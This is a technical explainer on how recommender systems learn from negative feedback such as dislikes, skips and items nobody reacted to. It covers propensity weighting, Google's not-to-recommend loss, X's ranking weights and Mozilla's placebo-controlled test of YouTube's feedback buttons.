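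False negatives matter again now that engineers are borrowing direct preference optimization (DPO) from chatbot training. DPO trains a model on chosen and rejected options without a separate reward model. In *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried it on Amazon data about toys, beauty products and household goods. They first trained a recommender to predict each customer's next item, then added DPO in a second stage, with the real next item as the chosen option and an unobserved item as the rejected one. The table gives their results for toys in NDCG@5, which scores a customer's held-out item 1 if it ranks first, 0.63 if second, 0.39 if fifth and 0 if lower.

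| Rejected item | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 0.0495 |
| Random unobserved item | 0.0491 |
| The highest-scoring unobserved item | 0.0497 |
| Random draw from the 50 highest-scoring | 0.0521 |

The first three results are practically the same, so DPO didn't help when the rejected items were random or when the single hardest item was always rejected. Drawing rejected items at random from the top 50 brought a gain of 5%. Huang and colleagues explain that always rejecting the hardest item can repeatedly lower the score of the same item the customer would have liked, while a random draw spreads the penalty over many items. Their tests with other pool sizes fit this, since pools of 10 and 100 both did worse than 50. But they didn't count how many rejected items were false negatives, and the gain could also come from the greater variety of rejected items. The test also gives credit only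 for the item the customer chose next, so it can't detect harm to other items the customer would have liked.

Huang and colleagues contrast items that received no feedback with language models' rejected answers, which they describe as strictly incorrect. That description is too strong, since a rejected answer can still be good. A more reliable difference is that someone has read the rejected answer, while the user may never have seen an item that received no feedback.

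A gentler approach is to admit that the label might be wrong. Liao, He and colleagues (2024), in *RosePO*, estimate for each user and pair a probability *ε* that the user would really prefer the rejected item:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(gap) − ε · log σ(−gap)

Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap between the two options, but this loss is smallest when σ(gap) = 1 − *ε*. For someone who loves romantic films, *Toy Story* is a fairly safe rejection, and an *ε* of 0.05 would aim for a gap of 2.9. *Before Sunrise* is much riskier, and an *ε* of 0.3 would aim for only 0.85. (The values of *ε* are made up.)

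Using more negatives does not always improve recommendations. *DynamicPO* (2026) tested a version of DPO that compares each chosen item with several negatives. Recommendation performance rose from 0.622 with one negative to 0.633 with three, then fell to 0.585 with 15, even though the training loss kept improving. The paper attributes the drop to easy negatives, which outweigh the few that the model still confuses with the chosen item.

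### Correcting for what people saw

All these methods would work better if the training program knew which items a person had seen. Suppose a feed has 1,000 viewers, of whom 80% would want a bread documentary and 20% a prank compilation. The feed shows the documentary to a random 100 viewers and the compilation to a random 900, and viewers click on whatever they see and want. The documentary gets 80 clicks and the compilation gets 180. Of the 900 viewers who never saw the documentary, 720 would have wanted it, but a simple method counts all 900 as evidence against it.

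The table shows the score that each method would give the two videos if nothing else affected their scores.

| Method | Bread documentary | Prank compilation |
|---|---|---|
| True share of viewers who want it | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Every non-click is a plain zero | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Confidence weighting, with a weight of 41 on clicks | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| BPR (only the gap matters) | −2.44 | −1.52 |
| Exposure model, with known chances of exposure | 0.80 | 0.20 |
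| Inverse propensity weighting, with known chances of exposure | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Inverse propensity weighting, with chances guessed from popularity | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Confidence weighting raises both scores but leaves them in the wrong order, and BPR also gets the order wrong. The two corrections fix the order in different ways.

An exposure model treats each non-click as having two possible explanations: the viewer didn't see the item, or saw it and didn't want it. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, introduced the approach, and *SamWalker++* (2020) gives a version for yes-or-no outcomes. If *e* is the chance that a viewer saw the item and *q* is the predicted chance of a click once they had, then Bayes' rule gives

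P(saw it | no click) = e(1 − q) / (e(1 − q) + 1 − e)

For the documentary, *e* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8, so each non-click gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.92, or about 0.022. The 920 non-clicks therefore count as about 20, and 80 clicks out of 100 give a score of 0.80. Because *q* is unknown at first, the program starts with a guess, calculates the weights, fits *q* again and repeats.

Liang and colleagues give the example of a Radiohead fan who hasn't played some of the band's songs. The model predicts that the fan would like these songs, so it estimates that the fan probably hasn't come across them and gives the missing plays little weight. It can also use other information about exposure, such as location. We can infer something about a New Yorker's taste from the restaurants they haven't visited in New York, but almost nothing from those they haven't visited in Las Vegas. The method matched or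 beat that of Hu and colleagues on four datasets, which covered music, scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to venues.

The same reasoning can cause the model to miss real rejections. If the fan heard a song and hated it, the model will still attribute the missing plays to lack of exposure. A feed that logs what appeared on each person's screen can avoid most of this guesswork.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the clicks instead. The propensity is the chance *e* that the person saw the item. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, use this loss for each pair:

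loss = (Y/e) · L₁ + (1 − Y/e) · L₀

*Y* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, *L*₁ is the loss if the target is 1, and *L*₀ is the loss if the target is 0. For each click on the documentary, *Y*/*e* is 10, so the click adds ten positive losses and subtracts nine negative ones. In effect, each viewer who clicked stands for ten viewers, nine of whom never had the chance to click. The 80 clicks count as 800 out of 1,000, which gives 0.80. This works in general because a click requires both seeing the item and wanting it, so *Y* averages *e* times the share of people who want the item, and dividing by *e* gives that share.

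Saito and colleagues object that exposure models favour items that many people see. In the example, the exposure model's loss gives the documentary the weight of 100 viewers and the compilation the weight of 900. This does no harm when each video's score can be fitted separately. But a real model has to fit thousands of items with a limited set of parameters, so it will fit the rarely seen ones less accurately.

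Inverse weighting makes the scores noisier. Saito and colleagues' variance formula implies a standard error of 0.09 for the documentary's score and 0.01 for the compilation's. If only about ten viewers had seen the documentary, each click would count 100 times and the error would be 0.28. Engineers limit the noise by setting a minimum for *e*, which brings back some of the bias. A minimum of 0.5 would cut the documentary's score to 0.16, below the compilation's again.

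Saito and colleagues tested the method on ratings from Yahoo's music service. The test set contained ratings of randomly selected songs, so the service's own choices didn't affect which songs were included. On a ranking measure similar to NDCG@5, inverse weighting beat the exposure model by 20.4%. On the rarer half of the songs, it beat the best alternative by 11.8%, although the exposure model was better at picking the single top song. In simulations, the benefit shrank as exposure became more uneven, because the noise grew.

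The hardest part is finding *e*, which *Bilateral Self-unbiased Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback* (2022) calls the critical issue. In the Yahoo test, Saito and colleagues estimated it by dividing each song's popularity by that of the most popular song and taking the square root. That estimate fails in the video example (last row of the table), where popularity is just the click rate. Dividing a click rate by its own square root narrows the gap between two videos but can't reverse their order. The same division can reverse the order for a group of viewers whose taste differs from that of viewers overall, which may be why it helped on real data. *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends propensity weighting to pairwise losses such as BPR's, where it still depends on a good estimate of *e*.

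### Looking for evidence that someone would say no

Rajpal and colleagues look for evidence that a person would turn an item down, rather than evidence that the person saw it. They work with a system at the software company Intuit that recommends nine business products during customer-support conversations. *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders* (2026), an earlier paper about this system, calls the choice of negatives the "dominant modeling lever". Intuit knows whether a customer who receives an offer buys within 30 days, but it makes no offer for most combinations of customer and product.

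The method builds simple rules from customer records, such as "a checking balance of at most $500 and direct deposits of at most $1,200". A rule can supply negatives for a product only if it passes four tests:

- At least 30 customers with known outcomes fit the rule.
- They bought the product much less often than average. Even a cautious estimate must put the reduction at 45% or more.
- The rule predicts non-purchase better than simpler versions of itself.
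- The effect is stronger for this product than for the others.

A language model then rejects rules that make no business sense.

On past offers with known outcomes, 94.9% of the negatives that passed the four tests were correct, meaning the customer hadn't bought. Random picks with the same mix of products would have been correct 91.4% of the time, so the tests helped modestly. The language model's review lowered the accuracy to 89.0%. All of these customers had received an offer, and the tests may be less accurate for customers who weren't selected for one.

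The next table shows how well the trained recommender ranked buyers above non-buyers. The measure is PR-AUC, for which 1 is perfect.

| Added negatives per purchase | Random | Evidence-based |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.591 | 0.584 |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| 6 | 0.559 | 0.568 |

With no added negatives, the score was 0.507. The paper's headline gain of 12.5% comes from adding four negatives, but the best score in the table came from adding two random ones. Evidence-based selection scored best at every number of negatives on three other measures, which evaluate recommendations at different points in the conversation. Its PR-AUC also varied much less with the number of negatives, which is useful to an engineer who can't test every setting.

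Whether the evidence rules outperform random negatives depends on how many positives are missing. On the thinned KuaiRec data with no positives hidden, random negatives gave a PR-AUC of 0.153 and the evidence rules gave 0.109, probably because the rules excluded useful examples. When the researchers hid three quarters of the positives, random negatives gave 0.094 and the rules gave 0.134.

Rajpal and colleagues also reversed the method, using rules about people's likes to keep those items out of the negatives. With three quarters of the positives hidden, this cut false negatives to 0.3%. It backfired on data from an online shop where most visitors leave very short histories, because the items it kept out sold half as often as the average candidate. On a news dataset that records which headlines each reader saw, at least 98% of the negatives with a known answer were correct under all the main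 sampling methods, and the choice of method made little difference.

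## Training a recommender on dislikes and skips

A dislike or a skip is easier to interpret than no reaction, because the person at least saw the item. Engineers can use these reactions in four places, and the table shows how each use would affect the viewer who disliked a prank video.

| Use of the dislike | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hides the prank, and perhaps its creator or category | Often too narrow or too broad |
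| Input feature | Marks the prank as disliked in the history that the model reads | The model may learn little about what to hold back |
| Training label | Trains the model to give the prank a low probability for this viewer | Needs a suitable loss |
| Ranking penalty | Takes points off videos that the viewer will probably dislike | Affects only videos that retrieval has already picked |

A filter works immediately and needs no training. But hiding one prank video doesn't stop the next one from appearing, and hiding a whole category removes too much. In *CONREC*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shopper who dislikes bulky footwear and wired audio equipment. Blocking all footwear and audio equipment would also hide slim shoes and wireless headphones. Platforms don't always hide even the flagged item. In the Kuaishou data that De Toni and colleagues analysed, about 8% of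 users saw a video again after flagging it.

### Google's not-to-recommend loss

Wang and colleagues made dislikes and skips training labels in Google's retrieval model. For a video that the viewer liked, the loss is still −log p(y | s), where *p* is the video's softmax probability. For a video that the viewer rejected, they use the probability of recommending anything else:

loss = −log(1 − p(y | s))

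The full objective adds up both kinds of label:

loss = −Σ r · log p(y | s) − Σ w · log(1 − p(y | s))

The first sum covers the liked videos and the second covers the rejected ones. Engineers choose the weights *r* and *w*.

In the earlier catalogue of three videos, the model gave the baking video a probability of 0.67, the car review 0.24 and the prank 0.09. A dislike of the prank gives a loss of 0.09, while a dislike of the baking video would give a loss of 1.09. The loss is largest when the model assigned a high probability to a video the viewer dislikes.

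A simpler idea would be to keep the usual loss and give disliked videos a negative weight. With a weight of −1, −log *p* becomes log *p*, and training would still lower the probability of the disliked video. The trouble appears in the gradients, which determine how hard training pushes. When the logit *z* of a video rises, its softmax probability rises at the rate

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

The chain rule then gives the gradient of each loss on the video's own logit:

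not-to-recommend: 1/(1 − p) · p(1 − p) = p

negative weight: 1/p · p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Here are the values for a disliked video with a probability of 0.001.

| | −log(1 − p) | log p |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Gradient on the probability | 1/(1 − p) = 1.001 | 1/p = 1,000 |
| Gradient on the logit | p = 0.001 | 1 − p = 0.999 |

Wang and colleagues reject negative weights because the gradient blows up as *p* approaches 0. The table shows that this is true of the gradient with respect to the probability. The gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds 1, but it doesn't shrink as *p* approaches 0, and log *p* has no lower limit. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by pushing down a video that already has almost no chance of appearing, and the numbers in the model can grow without bound. Wang and colleagues expect similar trouble from REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning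 method that could give a disliked video a negative reward.

The not-to-recommend loss avoids this because its push weakens as the video becomes less probable. In a huge catalogue, however, the push is weak from the start. Suppose an app has 10 million videos and the model gives a disliked one 1,000 times the average probability. That probability is still only 0.0001, so the dislike pushes the video's logit down by 0.0001, while a like would push it up by 0.9999.

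The not-to-recommend loss lowers an item's probability more slowly as that probability falls. If each training step moved the item's logit by exactly the gradient and the other logits did not change, halving a probability of 0.001 would take about 1,000 steps with this loss and one step with a negative weight.

The push is also no stronger than one that training already applies. When a viewer likes a baking video, the ordinary loss pushes every other video's logit down by its own probability. A not-to-recommend label with a weight of 1 pushes the disliked prank's logit down by the same amount, but raises the logits of all the other videos in proportion to their probabilities. In the three-video example, the push is −0.090 on the prank's logit, +0.066 on the baking video's and +0.024 on the car review's.

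Engineers can strengthen the push by raising *w*, but no single weight suits every video. A weight of 10,000 would make a dislike about as strong as a like for a video with a probability of 0.0001, but 1,000 times stronger than that for a video with a probability of 0.1. Wang and colleagues recommend tuning the weights to the strength and frequency of the feedback and to the size of the loss on positive labels. The problem may be milder in practice because engineers compute the softmax over a sample of the catalogue, which gives each video a higher probability unless they correct for the sample's size.

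### What the labels changed on a live platform

Google tested the loss on a short-form platform with billions of users. On the homepage, Wang and colleagues compared a retrieval model that ignored dislikes with three ways of using them.

| Use of dislikes | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| Input feature and training label | −2.44% |
| Removing disliked items from the history | −0.84% |
| Input feature only | −0.34% (not significant) |

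The second method stops the model from treating a disliked video as one more video the viewer chose to watch. Unlike the filter described above, it doesn't hide anything from the viewer. This correction alone produced about a third of the improvement that labels did, so part of the original problem was that the model counted disliked videos as signs of interest.

Labels had their largest effect on repeat dislikes of the same creator, which fell by 9.60%. The number of people who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05%, although the model hadn't trained on dismissals, which suggests that it learned something more general than how to avoid dislikes. The number of viewers also fell by 0.14%, which is too little to explain the fall in dismissals but would still mean 1.4 million fewer viewers for every billion.

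These are relative changes to a rare event. If people disliked one video in 3,400, as they do at VK, a 2.44% reduction would make it one in 3,485. The effect is small partly because Google's ranker and other later stages already respond to negative feedback, so the test measured only what retrieval could add.

In the platform's immersive feed, the dislike rate fell by 1.10% and repeat dislikes of a creator by 7.10%. Google also uses a model to estimate viewer satisfaction. By that measure, satisfied viewing didn't change and unsatisfied viewing fell by 0.35%. In tests with simulated users, labels also worked better than the input feature alone.

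A separate experiment in the immersive feed used skipped videos as negative labels. Wang and colleagues had expected broader benefits from skips because skips cover far more of what people don't want than dislikes do. The change raised the platform's measure of overall enjoyment by 0.40% and the diversity of recommendations by 0.88%, and cut repeated skips of the same creator by 1.44%. The number of people active for at least an hour a day also rose by 0.61%, which is good for the platform but not necessarily for people who later regret the time.

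### Learning from a history of rejections

In Google's test, adding dislikes to the history had little effect without matching labels. Other researchers have given rejected items a larger role in the model's input.

*Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev, 2025) trains two encoders, networks that condense a sequence of items into a list of numbers. The first predicts the next item a person will like from the items they liked before, and the second predicts the next item they will dislike from the items they disliked before. A third term in the loss moves the first encoder's prediction towards the next liked item and away from the person's disliked ones.

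Only the first encoder makes recommendations, but the second affects them because both encoders use the same list of numbers for each item, and training on dislikes changes those numbers. The drawback is that a new dislike doesn't affect a person's recommendations until the next round of training, except by keeping the item out of the liked history.

The researchers tested the model on film and toy data and on data from Kion, a Russian streaming service. They scored the rankings separately according to whether the person liked or disliked the next item. Each cell below gives NDCG@10 for liked items, which should be high, and then for disliked items, which should be low. The second figure is the first minus the published gap between them.

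| Dataset | Two encoders | Liked items only | Whole history, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.104 / 0.056 | 0.094 / 0.049 | 0.093 / 0.104 |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 0.054 / 0.037 | 0.051 / 0.034 | 0.055 / 0.052 |
| Amazon toys | 0.073 / 0.035 | 0.066 / 0.037 | 0.080 / 0.106 |
| Kion | 0.131 / 0.061 | 0.130 / 0.061 | 0.132 / 0.080 |

The two encoders ranked disliked items much lower than a model that learned from the whole history without distinguishing likes from dislikes. But a model that ignored disliked items did about as well, and ranked them even lower on both film datasets, so most of the drop in rank came from no longer treating dislikes as likes. The second encoder helped most clearly with finding liked items, where it improved the score by about 11% on the smaller film dataset and the toy dataset.

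These dislikes are also mild. Ivanova and colleagues set the boundary between likes and dislikes at the median rating, which is five stars for toys, so a four-star review counts as a dislike.

A single encoder can process both positive and negative reactions if each item is marked with the kind it received. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Positive Signals*, tried this at Tencent with models that predict whether a person will engage with a particular candidate item. They kept the history at a fixed length, filled half of it with recent positive reactions and half with recent negative ones, and sorted them all by time. The amount of computation stays almost the same because the negative items replace older positive ones.

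A plain marker changes every skipped item in the same way, even though skipping one prank video is much better evidence about another prank video than about a baking video. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a step that compares each past item with the candidate. This step can move the numbers representing a liked item towards those of the candidate, and the numbers representing a skipped item away from them, by an amount that depends on how the two items are related.

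The table gives the AUC of one of their five models. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Positive history | Mixed, with markers | Mixed, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec (short videos) | 0.836 | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| KuaiRand (short videos) | 0.609 | 0.662 | 0.666 |
| Tencent adverts | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.761 |

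All five models improved on all three datasets, by 1.9% to 9.6%. Most of the gain came from including negative items at all. On KuaiRec, every model did better with ten items, some positive and some negative, than with up to 500 positive ones. The exact proportion hardly mattered as long as 20% to 70% of the items were positive.

Cheng and colleagues also tested why the mixture helps. When they assigned the positive and negative markers at random, the models did worse than with positive items alone. When they replaced the negative items with random items from the catalogue, the results improved slightly on KuaiRec and got worse on the two larger datasets. So the models did use the information about which items people rejected. On the advert data, AUC improved two to four times as much for people with at most one positive reaction in their history as for people with four or more.

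On KuaiRec, however, "rejected" videos include any that the person watched for less than twice the video's length, even those watched once to the end. The KuaiRec result is therefore better evidence for including ordinary viewing than for including skips.

The evidence from live tests for interpreting skips is weaker. Pan and colleagues compared Kuaishou's ranker with a version that lacked the encoder for mixed feedback. With the encoder, total viewing time rose by 0.160% and taps on the button for fewer similar videos fell by 0.251%. The number of people who used the button fell by only 159, from 325,860. Two identical groups of this size would typically differ by several hundred by chance. A few heavy users can also account for many taps, so neither drop is strong evidence that people had less to complain about.

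### Predicting dislikes directly

The models above use negative feedback to improve their predictions of what people want, but CoNRec, which Chen and colleagues built at Alibaba, predicts which products a Taobao shopper will reject. It then removes any candidate that closely resembles a product it expects the shopper to reject. CoNRec can make these predictions in advance, so the shopper doesn't have to wait for a large language model to run.

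Chen and colleagues argue that reversing a positive recommender's ranking wouldn't work. The products it ranks last are usually ones the shopper doesn't care about, and most of those would never provoke a complaint.

The next dislike is also a poor training label. Taobao already hides the kinds of products a shopper has rejected several times, so the next dislike often concerns something else. Only 7% of next dislikes fell in the shopper's top disliked category, and 17% fell in the top four. Counting all dislikes over the next seven days raised those figures to 18% and 48%.

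CoNRec starts from a language model with 14 billion parameters and represents each product by a short code built from its title and picture. Training has three main steps:

- The model learns to translate between codes and product titles.
- It takes a multiple-choice test in which it has to pick out a product that someone rejected from among three that the person bought.
- It proposes products that a shopper will reject, and reinforcement learning rewards the good proposals.

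The reward for a proposal is

reward = similarity to the closest rejected product − γ · similarity to the closest welcome product

The rejected products are those the shopper dislikes over the following seven days, plus others that people who dislike those products also tend to dislike. The welcome products are those the shopper later reacts well to. The second term is a penalty, with its size set by γ, that makes the model less likely to reject all footwear because the shopper disliked one pair of shoes.

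Adding positive history unexpectedly lowered an earlier language-model recommender's accuracy at picking the disliked product from 20 candidates, from 28.9% with dislikes alone to 13.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the positive history being much longer, usually at least five times the length of the negative history. Cheng and colleagues avoided this imbalance by fixing the shares of positive and negative history. CoNRec instead starts reinforcement learning with three days of dislikes, then adds older dislikes, and adds the positive history last.

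In the test with 20 candidates, CoNRec chose the disliked product 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best earlier model and 5% by chance. Without a shortlist, CoNRec's 20 predictions included a product that the shopper disliked within the next week in only 4.4% of test cases, compared with 3.9% for the best earlier model.

The test with 20 candidates also overstates how well any filter would work, because exactly one of the 20 is always a dislike. A 30.5% error rate, spread over the 19 acceptable products, gives each a 1.6% chance of being picked by mistake. If those error rates carried over to a feed where one product in 1,000 would be disliked, the filter would remove about 23 acceptable products for each disliked one. A shop with plenty of candidates might accept that, since the Tencent filter described earlier did well despite many false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested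 CoNRec only on past data and leave live use to future work.

### Filtering with a guaranteed limit

None of these methods predicts how many unwanted items will remain. De Toni and colleagues limit that number with conformal risk control, a statistical method that works with any scoring model and doesn't require retraining.

The developer first chooses α, the largest acceptable share of recommendations that people will flag. The filter drops every item with a score below a threshold λ. To find the threshold, the developer takes *n* users whose reactions are known and calculates R(λ), the average share of flagged items in their recommendations at each threshold. The developer then uses the lowest threshold for which

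n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst case, in which a new user flags everything. The expected share of flagged items for a new user will be at most α if new users resemble the *n* known ones and raising the threshold never increases the flagged share.

With a limit of 1% and 999 known users, the average flagged share among them must be about 0.9% or less. With fewer than 99 users, no threshold qualifies, because 1/(*n* + 1) alone exceeds 1%. Flags are so rare that useful limits are much lower than 1%, and a limit of one in 2,000 requires at least 1,999 users.

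A filter can always keep unwanted recommendations within a set limit by recommending almost nothing. This is a serious problem when the filter scores videos by predicted watch time, since people sometimes watch objectionable videos for a long time. If an unwanted video has the highest score, raising the threshold removes every other video before that one.

De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos the person has watched before and didn't flag. People occasionally flag a video only on the second viewing, usually after barely watching it the first time, so the filter accepts only replacements that the person previously watched for long enough.

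The researchers tested the method on data from 5,657 Kuaishou users, with lists of 20 recommendations. The share of flagged items stayed within the limit when they removed items or replaced them with videos the person had already spent some time watching. Without the watch-time check, the replacements broke the guarantee. As the limit became stricter, removing items sharply lowered ranking quality. Replacing them preserved more of it, but both methods lost relevant videos the person hadn't seen. A limit of zero required removing or replacing every item.

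The guarantee applies to the average user, so a particular person can still get more unwanted videos than the limit allows. In the tests, people who rarely flagged anything got a larger reduction than people who flagged often. De Toni and colleagues explain that frequent flaggers raise the threshold for everyone, and suggest calibrating it separately for each person with enough data. The guarantee also covers only videos that people flag, so unwanted videos that someone skips without flagging don't count.

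A better scoring model lets the filter meet the same limit with fewer replacements. Signed graph models, which represent users and items as points connected by positive and negative links, seem like the best candidates. If two people dislike the same prank videos, the links let the model use one person's other reactions to predict the other's. SiReN, one such model, learns separate lists of numbers from positive and negative links and combines them. SIGFormer feeds the patterns of signed links into a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

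SiReN and SIGFormer did worse than expected. To reduce unwanted videos by the same amount, the filter had to replace more of their recommendations than of those from two graph models that ignored negative feedback. De Toni and colleagues suggest that Kuaishou users flag too few videos for a model to learn much from the negative links. Cheng and colleagues got a different result with models that had abundant low-engagement views to learn from.

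### Published penalties in the final ranking

The ranker has the last chance to act on negative feedback, and X is unusual in having published the weights it uses there.

X, then called Twitter, first released its recommendation code in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report, and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists 0.5 for a like. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X added its working weights to a fuller release on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the weights in that release as −234 for a report and still 0.5 for a like. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* follows the weight for "not interested" through later releases, until about the start of December 2026.

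| Release | "Not interested" | Report | Like | "Not interested" divided by like | Report divided by like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −74 (all negative feedback except reports) | −369 | 0.5 | 148 | 738 |
| August 2026 | −43.2 | −234 | 0.5 | 86 | 468 |
| About December 2026 | −55.72 | not given | 0.708 | 79 | not given |

The penalty for "not interested" fell from the equivalent of 86 likes in August to 79 in December. Mick describes the penalty as larger because its absolute value grew by 29%, but the weight of a like grew by 42% over the same period.

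X's weights, like Kuaishou's, apply to predicted probabilities, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, so these ratios don't mean that one press of "not interested" cancels 79 likes. With the December weights, a 1% chance of "not interested" lowers a post's score by 0.56 points, as much as a 79% chance of a like would raise it. A report by another user doesn't lower the score by a fixed amount, though it may affect later training or moderation.

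The large penalties partly make up for how rare the actions are. At VK, people like 99 videos for each one they dislike. With a penalty worth 79 likes, the average predicted dislike there would affect the total slightly less than the average predicted like. The weights don't simply track how severe an action is. In the August release, blocking an author had a weight of −31.2, a smaller penalty than for muting (−58.8) or "not interested".

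X also limits how far the penalties can lower a post's score. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the code compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero. These posts keep their relative order but rank below all others. Only 50 of a few thousand posts remain after scoring, so most posts in that band will never appear.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed Twitter's high weight on negative feedback in 2023 and concluded that people could improve their feeds by spending some time marking what they didn't want. The weight alone doesn't establish that, because pressing "not interested" on one post helps only if the model then predicts a higher chance of the same reaction to similar posts. If the predictions don't change, the posts stay in the same order,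 however large the penalty.

Nobody outside the company could check this in 2023, because Twitter had withheld its trained models. The 2026 release makes checking more feasible. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that outsiders can run the ranker themselves.

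## Testing whether a recommender responds to a dislike

Responsiveness is how much a recommender cuts similar items after a user reacts negatively to one. Most platforms keep their models private, though outsiders can run X's ranker, and even engineers with full access find responsiveness hard to measure. A platform has the records to count how many prank videos users saw in the week after disliking one, but that count wouldn't show what the dislike changed.

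### Why logs can't answer the question

Many people who dislike a prank video saw it because they had watched pranks before. They will probably see more pranks next week than other viewers do, even if the recommender responds strongly to the dislike.

Comparing each person's feed before and after a dislike can make the button look better or worse than it is, because the feed can also change for other reasons. Someone who is tired of pranks also starts skipping them, and the skips may change the feed. Feeds also drift without any feedback. In a trial on YouTube, Mozilla found that recommendations similar to a rejected video became rarer over time, while the effect of the feedback itself stayed about the same. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues had automated accounts do nothing but refresh the YouTube homepage, the share of videos on the topic they were tracking rose by about a third.

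Live metrics don't measure responsiveness either, as Wang and colleagues point out. The dislike rate fell by 2.44% in their live test at Google, but a recommender could achieve that by showing everyone fewer objectionable videos, without responding to anyone's dislike.

A proper test needs two histories that are identical except that only one contains the dislike. Any difference between the recommendations that follow is due to the dislike or to chance.

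### Simulating the same user twice

Inside a company, engineers can create such a pair by feeding invented histories to the model. Wang and colleagues did this 2,000 times for Google's retrieval model:

1. A simulated user works through 49 recommended items, reacting to them at random.
2. At the 50th item, the simulation splits in two. In one branch the user watches the item for a long time, and in the other the user watches for a long time and also presses dislike.
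3. The model makes its next recommendations in each branch.
4. The engineers count what share of them come from the same creator as the 50th item, or from the same cluster of similar content.

They then calculate

responsiveness = (share with dislike − share without dislike) / share without dislike

If 20 of 100 recommendations come from the prank's creator without the dislike and 8 of 100 do with it, the result is (0.08 − 0.20) / 0.20, or −60%.

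| How the model used dislikes | Similar content | Same creator |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| Input feature only | −22.7% | −22.8% |
| Input feature and training label | −60.8% | −64.1% |

The zeros are inevitable because a model that never receives the dislike has the same input history in both branches. In the other rows, the not-to-recommend loss, which uses dislikes as training labels, nearly tripled the response.

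Both branches of the simulation include a long watch, so the test measures how far a dislike can outweigh apparent interest. This case is useful because people sometimes watch a video closely before they object to it. The result might differ for someone who skips the video and then dislikes it. The simulation covers only retrieval, one step ahead, so it doesn't show how long the response lasts or how it affects ranking.

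A higher score on this test isn't always better. The woman at Tencent who objected to a video of people barbecuing rabbits still loved food videos, but a model that stopped showing her food videos altogether would score very well. An engineer who uses the test should also check whether the model still recommends the items a person wants after they dislike something.

A recommender can respond strongly to dislikes with little effect on platform-wide figures. With dislikes as an input feature, the model recommended almost 23% fewer items similar to disliked ones in the simulation, but the dislike rate in live use didn't change significantly. Responding to a dislike can only prevent later dislikes from the same person, and the average person in VK's data pressed dislike about once in six months.

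### A placebo button on YouTube

Outsiders can't feed histories to YouTube's model, but they can randomize the feedback YouTube receives when real users reject a video. Mozilla did this with volunteers who had installed its "Stop Recommending" extension. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned people to groups in which its button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history, or nothing.

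The button that sent nothing worked as a placebo. People in that group also rejected videos they didn't want and may have changed what they watched afterwards, but YouTube never received their rejections. Comparing the other groups with this one removes the main problem with logs.

Mozilla analysed data from 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them ever rejected a video, and they rejected 30,314 in total, or about five each. Each group therefore had roughly 1,200 people who supplied useful data.

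The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a pair a "bad recommendation" if the two were too similar. For example, someone rejected a video about horror films with scary twist endings, and YouTube then recommended one from the same channel about scary opening scenes. Research assistants labelled 44,434 pairs by hand, and Mozilla trained a model to estimate the similarity of the rest.

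Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the reductions in the last column of the table. The rates in the middle come from Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022), which mistakenly describes them as shares of participants rather than of video pairs.

| What the button sent | Bad recommendations among hand-labelled, high-risk pairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
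| Nothing | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

These rates are high because the researchers calculated them from pairs that were especially likely to be similar. Across all pairs, Mozilla's model estimated a rate of about 2.3% without feedback. If the same reductions apply across all pairs, 1,000 later recommendations would include about 23 similar videos without feedback, 20 after "Not interested" and 13 after "Don't recommend channel".

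One participant in Mozilla's study removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their history. YouTube then recommended dozens of videos with the same formula, about people who drank lava lamps or ate silica gel, and within about two months it recommended the original video again. Removing a video from the history may even make YouTube more likely to recommend it again, because YouTube no longer has a record that the person watched it.

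YouTube objected to how Mozilla judged similarity. In The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said that viewers can ask to avoid particular videos or channels, but not whole topics or speakers. She said that filtering out topics could create echo chambers. Hernandez also noted that the volunteers weren't representative of YouTube's users.

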